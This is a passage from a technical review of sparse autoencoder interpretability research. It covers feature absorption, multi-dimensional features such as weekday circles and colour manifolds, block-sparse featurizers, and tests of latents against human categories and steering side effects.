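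The researchers trained six kinds of SAE on the representations that three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Gemma 4 E2B) produced for captioned photographs. Most of these dictionaries don't specify which latents are parents, so they built hierarchies by linking latents according to how often one was active when the other was. They used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to score them.

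Even in a standard TopK dictionary, about a third of the latents fit into a hierarchy. Children were generally more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent, and parents were often active without any of their children. These scores leave out the worst cases of absorption. If the bird latent were never active when the robin latent was, the method wouldn't link them.

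Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a kind of Matryoshka SAE that nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes. For CLIP, about 1,150 of the 3,340 latents in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper, compared with about 80 of 2,120 for TopK. The Matryoshka design that Bussmann and colleagues used had less absorption than TopK, but its latents were mostly abstract, and parents and children did not clearly differ in specificity. H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy, satisfied the rules about which latents are active together, but its children were rarely more specific than their parents, and soft absorption remained.

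Some of the hierarchies look familiar. One put chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, but it also put angels under birds, probably because of their wings. Another grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look different but are all connected with the word "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute this grouping to CLIP's training on captions. Since the grouping seems to come from the encoder, the dictionary may well have captured it accurately.

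The scores rely on similarity between image representations rather than on human judgements, although the researchers also checked several of them against the known categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Uneven activation is not always a mistake, because a model can be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. The rules about strength should therefore hold on average rather than for every image.

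### An error or an economical code?

Absorption loses no information, since anyone who reads the decoder directions as well as the activations can recover "bird" exactly. In the robin example, the contribution along the "bird" direction is 1 for a sparrow, from the bird latent, and 1.41 × 0.71 = 1 for a robin, from the robin latent. Similarly, people who report seeing a robin don't add that they saw a bird. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use the mismatch between encoder and decoder to discover which concepts are nested.

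*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, which supports this view. Under that definition, "birds other than robins" is as much a concept as "bird", so a latent that responds to all birds except robins has no gaps as a detector of that concept, and the mistake is in labelling it "bird".

The cheapest code can also leave out the specific concepts. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, "absorption" has this different meaning. They imagine an input with *k* members of a family, such as several kinds of fruit, each represented as the shared direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. Under an L0 penalty with weight λ, a latent for each member costs λk and leaves no error. A single latent for the shared direction costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is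 cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two members and 0.33 with four. The optimal code tends to use a robin latent that absorbs "bird" when robins appear alone, but may use a general bird latent when several kinds of bird appear together. The code therefore depends on which things appear together and on the researcher's choice of λ, and neither is evidence of how the model uses the concepts.

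This makes it hard to read an absorbing dictionary as a list of the model's own concepts. Changing the loss from BatchTopK to Matryoshka cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 in the same layer of the same model, so at least one of the two dictionaries misrepresents how that layer divides up information. The claim under test also requires a latent to follow its factor across all inputs. A "bird" latent that does not activate on robins fails that requirement, whichever dictionary is wrong and even if the code is efficient.

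Bussmann and colleagues go further and argue that the model may use the general concept that the dictionary has lost. They point out that when they replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well with Matryoshka SAEs as with other designs at higher L0 values, even though the Matryoshka reconstructions were less accurate. This suggests that Matryoshka SAEs keep more of the information the model uses, but it isn't evidence that the model uses any particular concept.

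Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tie latents to the model's computation more directly. They score each latent by its activation multiplied by how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to the latent's direction. After each round of training, they keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score and use its encoder directions as a fixed core for the next round. Seven rounds on a dictionary with about 65,000 latents left a core of 197. Because the score depends on a latent's activation, it can't detect when a general latent should have been active but wasn't.

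In Shi and colleagues' scale of evidence about features, claims about a network's computation need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. For robins, researchers could estimate the "bird" direction from other birds only, then remove it from the model's activations on robins. If the model uses one shared factor, its answers to general questions, such as whether the bird lays eggs, should get worse by about the same amount for robins as for sparrows, but it should still answer questions about what sets robins apart. In that case, an absorbing latent has merged two things that the model uses separately. If removing the direction affects answers about sparrows but not robins, the model probably has a separate representation of robins that already includes their being birds, and the absorbing latent matches it.

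For first letters, the "short" experiment points to a dictionary error, because the latent's effect on spelling came entirely from a direction that the model also used for other words beginning with "s". The evidence for natural categories is less clear. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues added directions for whole families and for individual members to the activations of Pythia 160M. Both kinds of direction raised the model's score for the family's name by about the same amount. A "robin" direction might do this because it contains the shared "bird" direction, or because later layers link robins to birds. Removing the shared part from the "robin" direction before adding it would help distinguish these explanations. If the score for "bird" still rose, the model would have a way to link robins to birds that doesn't depend on the shared direction.

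## Colours, weekdays and other concepts without separable axes

A different penalty could give "bird" a latent that also covers robins, but it would not give the day of the week its own latent if the model arranges the seven days in a circle. No single direction passes through all the points of a circle in order. Some researchers conclude that many concepts need several dimensions, and that a latent, which has only one direction, is the wrong unit for describing them.

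### Features that need several dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for each input in some set. A feature with several numbers is reducible if a rotation and shift of its axes can split it into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet either of these conditions:

- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b).
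- **Mixture:** the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and *b* is always zero in one of them.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation makes it either separable or a mixture. Latitude and longitude might be separable. The breed of a dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, since a dog of one breed has a value of zero for all the others.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature *f* comes to each:

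separability index = the minimum, over all rotations, of I(a; b)

mixture index = the maximum, over all *v* and *c*, of P(|v·f + c| < ε × RMS(v·f + c))

Here I(a; b) is mutual information, which is zero if knowing one part gives no information about the other. A low separability index therefore means the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit inside a thin, straight band, whose width depends on ε and the root mean square (RMS) of the values. A high mixture index suggests many inputs lie on a lower-dimensional piece.

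Points spread evenly around a circle of radius one are irreducible. Their horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1, and must be 1 or −1 when the horizontal one is 0. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. With ε = 0.1, the best band holds only about 22% of the points.

### Circles for weekdays and months

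To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse dictionaries by the similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from a GPT-2 dictionary, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices. A dictionary for the language model Mistral 7B also contained circles for days and months, with "winter" between December and January. The researchers inspected about 2,000 of its groups and found no other clear cases.

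They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

In the two larger models, the researchers replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day or month almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. For weekdays in Mistral, the plane found by grouping latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled days. When the researchers moved the activation to other points in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

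These results are good evidence that the plane matters to the computation, but weaker evidence that the circle is a single unit. If the model instead had seven overlapping directions in the plane, one for each day, and later layers responded to whichever gave the largest reading, the answer would still depend on the angle and not on the distance from the centre. Mistral also places "very late on Monday" part of the way towards Tuesday, but a blend of two day directions could produce that too. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and that it is unclear whether multi-dimensional features are the best description of what models use.

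### Irreducible features and integral dimensions

In this definition, whether two dimensions are separable depends on how often their values occur together, whereas in psychology, Garner's tests of separability measure whether people can judge one dimension while ignoring the other. Two dimensions can be separable by either standard but not by the other.

Suppose a model represents brightness and saturation along two directions, and their values follow a joint normal distribution. A rotation can always make the two components of a normal distribution independent, so the feature is reducible, even though people perceive the dimensions as integral. Now suppose an experimenter draws figures whose sizes and tilts form a ring when plotted against each other. If the model represents size and tilt along perpendicular directions, the feature is irreducible, even though people can easily judge either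 one alone.

The definition also allows only straight axes. If colours fill a disc, with hue as the angle and saturation as the distance from the centre, hue and saturation can be independent, but the disc still counts as irreducible because no pair of straight axes is independent.

The weekday circle needs two coordinates but represents only one factor, the day. Neither coordinate is a property people would try to attend to, so the question of integrality doesn't arise. Colour is a more useful case because it has several factors whose relations psychologists have measured.

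### Capture, tiling and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for shapes in the activations of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that varied one concept, such as "They are 40 years old", and plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation. Ages and temperatures formed curved lines, and years formed a helix. Colours, which the prompts gave as hex codes (six characters for the amounts of red, green and blue), formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as the other dimension. The researchers call these shapes concept manifolds, but note that they haven't shown that the shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

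They also moved activations along the shapes, from the average position for one range of values to the average for the next. The model's likely next words changed smoothly, for example from "freezing" through "warm" to "burning" as the temperature rose. The positions therefore affect what the model writes. But moving along a straight line might produce a similar sequence of words for temperature, so the smooth change alone doesn't show that the curve matters.

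A dictionary can represent a manifold in three ways. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole shape. The group has at most as many latents as the flat space containing the shape has dimensions (two for a circle, which lies in a plane). The other two ways are forms of *tiling*, in which each latent is active on part of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling *shattering* if the parts hardly overlap, and *dilution* if several redundant latents are active at every point.

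| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents for the whole shape | Few | Many | Many |
| Latents active at one point | The whole group | One or a few | Several, with overlaps |
| Relation between latents | Active together | Rarely active together | Mixed |

A circle illustrates why a sparsity penalty can favour tiling. Two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct every point exactly if a decoder bias shifts the circle so that no activation has to be negative. Both latents are then active almost everywhere, for an L0 of 2. Twelve latents that tile the circle evenly, with only the nearest one active, have an L0 of 1 and an average squared error of about 0.02. If the loss is the squared error plus λ times L0, the twelve latents have the lower loss whenever λ is above about 0.02. For the days of the week, seven latents, one per day, give exact reconstruction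 with an L0 of 1.

Engels and colleagues found the same thing when they trained small SAEs on points from a circle. An SAE with two latents used both on every point. With ten, the latents spread out around the circle at positions with no special significance.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose a manifold lies in a subspace of *k* dimensions and the dictionary contains *k* latents that span it. Suppose also that the cosine similarity between any two decoder directions, ignoring its sign, is at most μ, with

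μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is small, those *k* latents alone reconstruct it with an error of about the same order. For a circle, *k* is 2, so any two directions in the dictionary must have a similarity below 1/3, which puts them at least about 70 degrees apart. Neighbours among the twelve latents above are 30 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.87. The theorem also assumes that an idealised procedure, not the SAE's own encoder, chooses the active latents. It therefore describes a dictionary that would capture the manifold, but gives no reason to expect training to find one.

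The first test of these ideas used artificial activations, each the sum of points from four of 48 known shapes. A TopK dictionary captured the shapes best with an intermediate number of active latents (*k*). With too few, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with too many, the dictionary diluted the shapes.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama's activations, with widths of about 33,000 and 66,000, and generally found dilution. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the variation these explained. The explained variation kept rising well beyond the number of latents needed for capture. Individual latents tended to respond to limited regions of a manifold, such as one day of the week.

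The latents for years were an exception to this local pattern. Some responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Decade and last digit are crossed factors because every digit occurs in every decade, and people can easily consider either one alone. A last-digit latent with the same activation in every decade would pass the filtering test even though the years lie on a curve.

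### What colour latents respond to

A latent might respond to blue at every lightness, to light colours of every hue, or only to light blue. A light-blue latent is a combination latent, but people perceive hue and lightness as integral dimensions, so it would not conflict with human perception the way a "red circle" latent does. People also have everyday words for combinations of hue and lightness, including "navy" and "pink".

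In the dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues studied, colour latents had mixed selectivity across hue, meaning that a latent did not simply respond to one hue. Such latents are harder to reconcile with human perception than a "light blue" latent. If a latent responded to some reds and some greens but not to the yellows between them, its label would have to join colours people see as very different. The plots show activation against hue only. Testing whether the latents also depend on lightness would require varying both, for example by using light and dark versions of each hue.

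The latents may also reflect a model that arranges colours differently from people. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared activations with CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The study gave six models thousands of colour descriptions, some plain ("dark green") and some figurative ("garden's darkest night"). For every layer, it scored how well the similarities between activations matched those between the colours, with 1 being a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0 to about 0.2, peaking in the early to middle layers and falling towards the output. Agreement between languages was higher, at about 0.15 to 0.7.

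Simple classifiers still identified colours with 96.7% accuracy at the layers where the match with CIELAB was best, so a model can contain plenty of information about colour without arranging colours as people see them. The low scores may also understate how human-like the colour information is, because Loyola and colleagues compared whole activations. A name like "garden's darkest night" also conveys gardens and night, which affect the activation but not the colour. Bhalla and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same sentence for every colour. Colours can therefore form a bowl-shaped surface in a few chosen dimensions even if the overall match is weak.

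Vision models have colour in their input, and they can also be judged against the categories people divide colours into. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compares image encoders with COLIBRI, a model of human colour categories with gradual borders. It controls for distance in colour space, so an encoder gets no credit for agreeing with people merely because two colours are close together. The same control would be useful for latents, because a latent that covers an arbitrary range of hues will overlap with some human category even if its borders don't match people's.

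Sparse coding of images can also mix colour with dimensions that people do separate. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) notes that when researchers apply sparse coding to small patches of colour photographs, each unit varies with colour, shape and illumination together. It conjectures that separating colour from shape will require models with several stages, because a single weighted sum of patterns is too simple. If so, some of the mixing in a dictionary comes from the dictionary's simplicity, not from the brain or network it is meant to describe.

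### The geometry that each design assumes

An SAE's design determines which regions of activation space its latents can respond to. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each design therefore assumes something about how concepts are arranged. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK dictionary keeps only the most strongly activated latents, which lets it divide the space by angle. But it keeps the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

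A ReLU latent can pick out a single weekday even when the seven days are evenly spaced on a unit circle. If Monday lies at (1, 0), its projection onto that direction is 1, while the projections for Sunday and Tuesday are about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 selects Monday alone. A single latent would fail for a concept whose activations lie near the centre of the circle, because any latent that is active at the centre is also active for some of the days.

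Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in a plane, some of them too close to the centre for a flat boundary to isolate. ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected an outer cluster perfectly (F1 of 1) but never scored above about 0.5 on an inner one. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

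The researchers also designed an alternative called SpaDE, which compares an input with a set of learned points instead of directions. The closest points receive activations that add up to 1. SpaDE detected both the inner and the outer cluster perfectly, and in the vision model DINOv2 it had latents that perfectly identified a few image classes, such as French horns. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best design in general, and they tested only concepts that exclude one another.

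That restriction is important for crossed factors. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if an activation is the sum of points from two manifolds, a dictionary of learned points will cover the combinations and not the separate manifolds. If one manifold represented colour and the other shape, a learned point would stand for something like "red circle". SpaDE could therefore be better than a standard SAE at finding curved or compact concepts, but worse at separating colour from shape. In their Llama experiments, SpaDE's reconstructions also explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% or more for the five kinds of SAE described above.

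### Learning subspaces instead of directions

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but builds it from blocks of, say, three decoder directions instead of single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with that of Bhalla and colleagues, describes block-sparse featurizers, which limit the number of active blocks but allow any values inside an active block, including negative ones. In the simplest version, the encoder computes a short list of numbers z₁, z₂, … for each block, and only the *k* blocks with the greatest Euclidean length ‖z‖ stay active. A block of two directions could represent the whole weekday circle by itself, with the length showing that a day is present and the angle showing which one.

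Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the block's length nor the reconstruction, so the axes are arbitrary, as they are in people's similarity judgements of integral dimensions. Fel and colleagues therefore ignore the learned axes and describe each block by the directions along which its output varies most. A block is more like one of Gärdenfors's domains than like a single dimension.

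The first test of the method used artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Its three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. These data fit the method's assumptions exactly, so real activations are a harder test.

For the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy using separate latents or blocks of several directions. Blocks save bits partly because there are fewer units to identify. Choosing 10 active blocks from 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate latents from 3,000 takes about 239. Blocks also need bits for the values inside them, but the total was still lowest with two to four directions per block. When blocks were allowed 16 directions, they used about three on average. Fel and colleagues conclude that most visual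 concepts in the model have two to four dimensions. However, the average depends on what the method groups together, since a block that merged three one-dimensional factors would also use three dimensions.

An older vision model, InceptionV1, provides a clearer case. Researchers already knew that some of its neurons detect curves, each within a narrow range of orientations, and that SAE latents divide orientation in a similar way. A single block, however, covered every orientation. Three patterns, which repeat every 360, 180 and 120 degrees as the curve turns, explained 89% of the block's variation. This helps explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down.

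The experiment on lighting comes closest to a filtering test. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit and a teapot, while moving the sun around them. One block tracked the amount of light and another the amount of shadow, whichever object was in the scene. Since the lighting and the object varied independently, this is evidence that the blocks separate lighting from object. The researchers chose these blocks by their responses to the same renderings, so a stricter test would use new objects.

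Other blocks combine properties that people can separate. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving within a "hat" block changed the angle of the brim, the shape of the crown and the direction the hat faced. Fel, Kowal and Byun introduce the idea in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* with trees that vary in size, leaf colour and species. People can judge a tree's size while ignoring the colour of its leaves, so a "tree" block would contain several domains in Gärdenfors's sense. Blocks seem to group properties that belong to the same kind of object, whether or not those properties are integral.

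The results so far also come from vision. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language, where structure may be hierarchical or change over time. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) tried a different method on language, in which each latent multiplies two readings of an activation instead of using one. Combinations of these latents can describe curved regions like cones and bowls, and one set arranged the first digits of years in an off-centre circle.

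### From a curved shape to an integral concept

It would be a mistake to infer from a curved representation that a concept is integral. Consider an idealised version of the colour surface, where a colour with hue angle *h* and distance *r* from the axis lies at

(r cos h, r sin h, r²)

and lightness depends only on *r*. The third coordinate then gives the lightness of every colour, whatever its hue. A latent along this direction would pass the filtering test for lightness.

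Hue is harder to read with a single latent. Suppose red lies at *h* = 0, and three reds of different lightness have *r* equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their readings along the red direction have the same three values, and no correction from the third coordinate makes them equal. A latent for red would therefore depend on lightness, even though a latent for lightness could ignore hue. A later layer that computes angles could still recover hue exactly. Whether a system separates both factors, one or neither depends on how it reads the surface.

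How well people separate dimensions also varies with the task. *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories* (2026) describes how COLIBRI was built from a study of 2,496 people, whose answers yielded separate categories for hue, saturation and intensity. People can thus learn to name hue and lightness separately, as in "dark green", and colour experts separate the dimensions better than others do. Yet lightness can still slow them down when they sort colours by hue.

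Distances between activations also can't show whether a model treats two factors as separate. The ordinary distance between two activations is Euclidean by definition, so it would be Euclidean for perpendicular colour and shape directions just as for hue and lightness. To compare a model with people on this point, researchers need to test how the model uses the two factors, for instance by asking it to judge one while the other varies.

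### Recovering the whole from a group of latents

Defenders of sparse dictionaries can reply that tiling loses nothing if researchers read the latents together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles this way, by grouping the latents of ordinary SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly across different SAEs, but the positions of points along a given manifold matched closely. Dictionaries trained with different seeds may therefore differ partly because they divide the same shape in different places.

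Finding the right group of latents is difficult. Engels and colleagues matched latents by decoder direction, but latents for distant parts of a shape can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to data on which latents were active together. The model estimates how strongly each pair is linked after allowing for all the other latents. A positive link means the two tend to be active together, and a negative link means they tend to exclude each other. Either can be a sign of a shared manifold. For example, the latents for Monday and Thursday are rarely active at once but belong to the same circle.

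Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly, while similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But nine latents are a small test, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because latents with mixed selectivity blur the links between groups.

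Even a successful group of latents does not provide a list of separate factors. It can give a colour's position on the surface, but someone still has to decide whether to describe that position by hue and lightness or by another pair of scales. Grouping latents also doesn't make each one useful on its own. Strengthening a "Wednesday" latent pushes the activation outward from the circle, but changing Wednesday to Thursday requires moving the activation around the circle, with one latent weakening as another strengthens.

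## Tests against known factors and human judgements

Researchers can also compare whole sets of active latents with human concepts, without first deciding which latent stands for which concept. A 2026 study by Chen Shani and colleagues found that language models sort words into roughly the same categories as people do, but mostly fail to reflect which members of a category people consider typical. For example, people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In a follow-up, Bolik and colleagues tested whether active latents match human judgements better than the activations themselves do.

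### Categories and typicality

The human data came from experiments in the 1970s in which people rated how typical things were of categories such as birds. Bolik and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. If "hawk" activates 40 latents, "robin" activates 50, and 30 are active on both, the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5.

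To test category boundaries, the researchers grouped the words into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored how well the clusters matched the categories, from about 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). In Gemma 3 270M, the latents matched the human categories no better than the activations did, and their best score was slightly lower. To test typicality, the researchers ranked the members of each category by their similarity to the category's name. For most categories, the correlation with the human ranking was close to zero. The latents' rankings agreed more with rankings based on the activations than with human rankings, so much of the mismatch with people probably comes from the model.

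The similarity measure ignores how strongly each latent is active. If a "bird" latent had an activation of 8 on "robin" and 3 on "penguin", the measure would treat the two words alike, even though the activations followed typicality. Typicality also differs from separability, since people who find penguins atypical can still judge whether something is a bird while ignoring its size.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

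The second experiment comes closer to a filtering test. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a latent for "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before the noun. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences, each adding up to five compatible adjectives to a noun, such as words for colour, size or condition. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents originally active on the noun were no longer active on it once it had adjectives. This share grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer.

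Some of these losses may be harmless. The noun follows an article in "This is a shovel" but an adjective in "This is a yellow shovel", so a latent for "noun after an article" should go silent when the adjective is added. Consistent with this, the first adjective usually silenced the most latents. But later adjectives also silenced a substantial share, and they don't change the grammar in the same way.

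Bolik and colleagues considered whether interference could explain why adding an adjective silences some of a noun's latents. Because decoder directions overlap, adding "yellow" could make a latent for "shovel" less active. They simulated this by adding up to 2,000 random decoder directions to the noun's activation. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, adding positive amounts of these directions silenced about as many latents as real adjectives did. But the losses from real adjectives tended to grow with depth, while the simulated losses did not. They concluded that interference probably contributes but can't explain the whole pattern.

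But random directions may be a poor substitute for an adjective. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that interference depends on how often and how strongly latents are active together, as well as on the angles between them. Overlapping latents can also reinforce each other. The latents for "yellow" and "shovel" may therefore affect each other differently from how 2,000 random latents would.

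Absorption is another possible explanation. Bolik and colleagues think it is not the main cause, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way as other designs. This comparison is weak because all the Matryoshka dictionaries, and none of the others, were for Gemma models. A difference between the models could have hidden an effect of the design.

The content may also have been present at an earlier layer. The researchers checked this by applying the same dictionary to activations from all the preceding layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the silenced latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The model could have used this information and then removed it, so a dictionary for a single layer would miss it. But the share was lower in early and late layers, and a dictionary trained on one layer may misread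 activations from another.

Among these previously active latents, about 80% had values near zero before the nonlinearity at the layer where they went silent. So the adjective had mostly weakened the activation's match with the latent's direction rather than pushing the activation the opposite way. In Mistral 7B, however, almost all of them had clearly negative values.

None of these explanations accounts for all the losses. The 20% to 60% figure is also not a failure rate for latents that track objects, because the researchers did not identify which latents those were. Replacing "yellow" with "red", instead of adding an adjective, would keep the grammar and sentence length the same. It would also make the experiment a filtering test.

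### Whether the model itself combines factors

If the model represents "shovel" differently after "yellow", a dictionary that uses different latents may be accurate. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied a similar question without training a dictionary. They looked at words that belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and divided each word's average activation in each class into four parts:

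average(word, class) = overall average + word part + class part + interaction

The interaction is what is specific to "walk" as a verb, beyond what "walk" has in both classes and what all verbs share. Suppose that on one coordinate the averages are 2 for "walk" as a noun, 6 for "walk" as a verb, 4 for "plan" as a noun and 12 for "plan" as a verb. The overall average is 6, the word part for "walk" is −2, and the class part for verbs is 3. These add up to 7 for "walk" as a verb, but the actual value is 6, so the interaction is −1. If changing a noun to a verb had the same effect on every word, all interactions would be zero. This is the same condition as in the earlier test of whether changing blue to red has the same effect on circles as on squares.

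The researchers applied the method to six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used 78 words that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. To avoid mistaking noise for an interaction, they estimated every part separately on two halves of the data and measured how closely the estimates agreed.

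For nouns and verbs, the word part accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation among the averages at the deepest layer, and the interaction for 10% to 24%. The interaction was larger than the class part, so less than half of the squared difference between a word's noun and verb averages was shared by all the words. For subjects and objects, the interaction accounted for only 5% to 9%, about as much as the class part.

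The word and class parts were nearly perpendicular, so removing the shared class direction left more than 99% of the word part intact. But when the researchers removed both the word part and the shared class direction, a classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model, and its subject uses from its object uses with 84% accuracy. The model therefore has a general direction for the class as well as differences specific to each word. A latent for "walk as a verb" could reflect one of those differences and need not be a product of the sparsity penalty.

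Some interactions can be expected in a language model because a word's noun and verb uses can differ in meaning. For example, "play" can mean a theatre performance as a noun and what children do in a park as a verb. To remove this source of interaction, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled each effect. When the language contained no interaction, networks with a ReLU still developed a small one. Its median size was about 0.6% in the widest networks, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A nonlinear network can thus combine factors that are independent in its data, although the effect here was much smaller than in the language models.

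An earlier experiment found the opposite problem, in which the model kept factors apart but the dictionary missed one of them. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each sentence has three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which they first appear. For each value of each attribute, the researchers made a vector by averaging the model's activations over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average.

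Adding one vector per attribute to the overall average approximated the activations well. When the researchers swapped a single vector to change an attribute, the model made the same prediction more than 80% of the time as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence with the new value. Editing latents in SAEs trained on these sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name, but only by altering more latents. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect.

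In one part of the model, the repeated and non-repeated names both influenced the answer, but the SAEs learned clear latents for many of the non-repeated names and few of the repeated ones. The vectors for the non-repeated names were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names. The loss had evidently favoured the factor with the longer vectors. The researchers had not fully tuned their SAEs, so better training might reduce this imbalance.

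### Detecting and steering known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested more factors at once, using generated sentences that vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B activations from about 383,000 of these sentences. Most latents were sensitive to only one concept, which is the most direct evidence so far that latents can follow factors that vary independently.

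However, each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers for a concept improved noticeably as latents were added, up to at least ten. A latent can still count as specific to science if it is active on only some of the sentences about science. The result therefore supports the claim that a latent responds to one factor, but not that it responds whenever that factor is present.

The researchers also made pairs of concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together in the training data. Most methods got worse at recovering the concepts once the correlation exceeded 0.5. Even supervised classifiers were affected, although they did much better than the SAEs overall. Finding a clean latent for a factor in balanced test sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary trained on ordinary text will have one, if that factor usually occurs together with another.

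To quantify the side effects of steering, which means changing a latent's activation to alter the model's behaviour, Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity as

selectivity = change in the target / sum of the changes in all other concepts' values

where each change is the absolute difference in log probability. The average for most dictionaries was between 0.25 and 0.33. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. If there are eight other values, each changes by half as much as the target on average. The best latents did much better, with scores around 1 or higher.

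The side effects were predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. If one latent raises the score for past tense by 1 and another by 3, using both raises it by about 4. The researchers infer that the latents act on separate parts of the activation space, even though their effects on the model's output overlap.

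The detection and steering tests may have used different latents, so they don't establish that the same latent can detect one concept but control several. For steering, the researchers chose the latent with the greatest estimated influence on a concept at the final layer, which may not be the one that best detects that concept. They also generally set the latent to five times its highest normal activation, which could cause side effects that don't occur in ordinary use.

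Latents may still be an improvement on neurons. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) compared the two in models of heart recordings. It adjusted one latent or one neuron until a classifier's reading for a target concept changed by the same amount in each case, then measured the effect on concepts from other families. The latents had smaller side effects in all ten comparisons. However, neurons are a modest standard for selectivity, since many are polysemantic.

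### Making interventions more isolated

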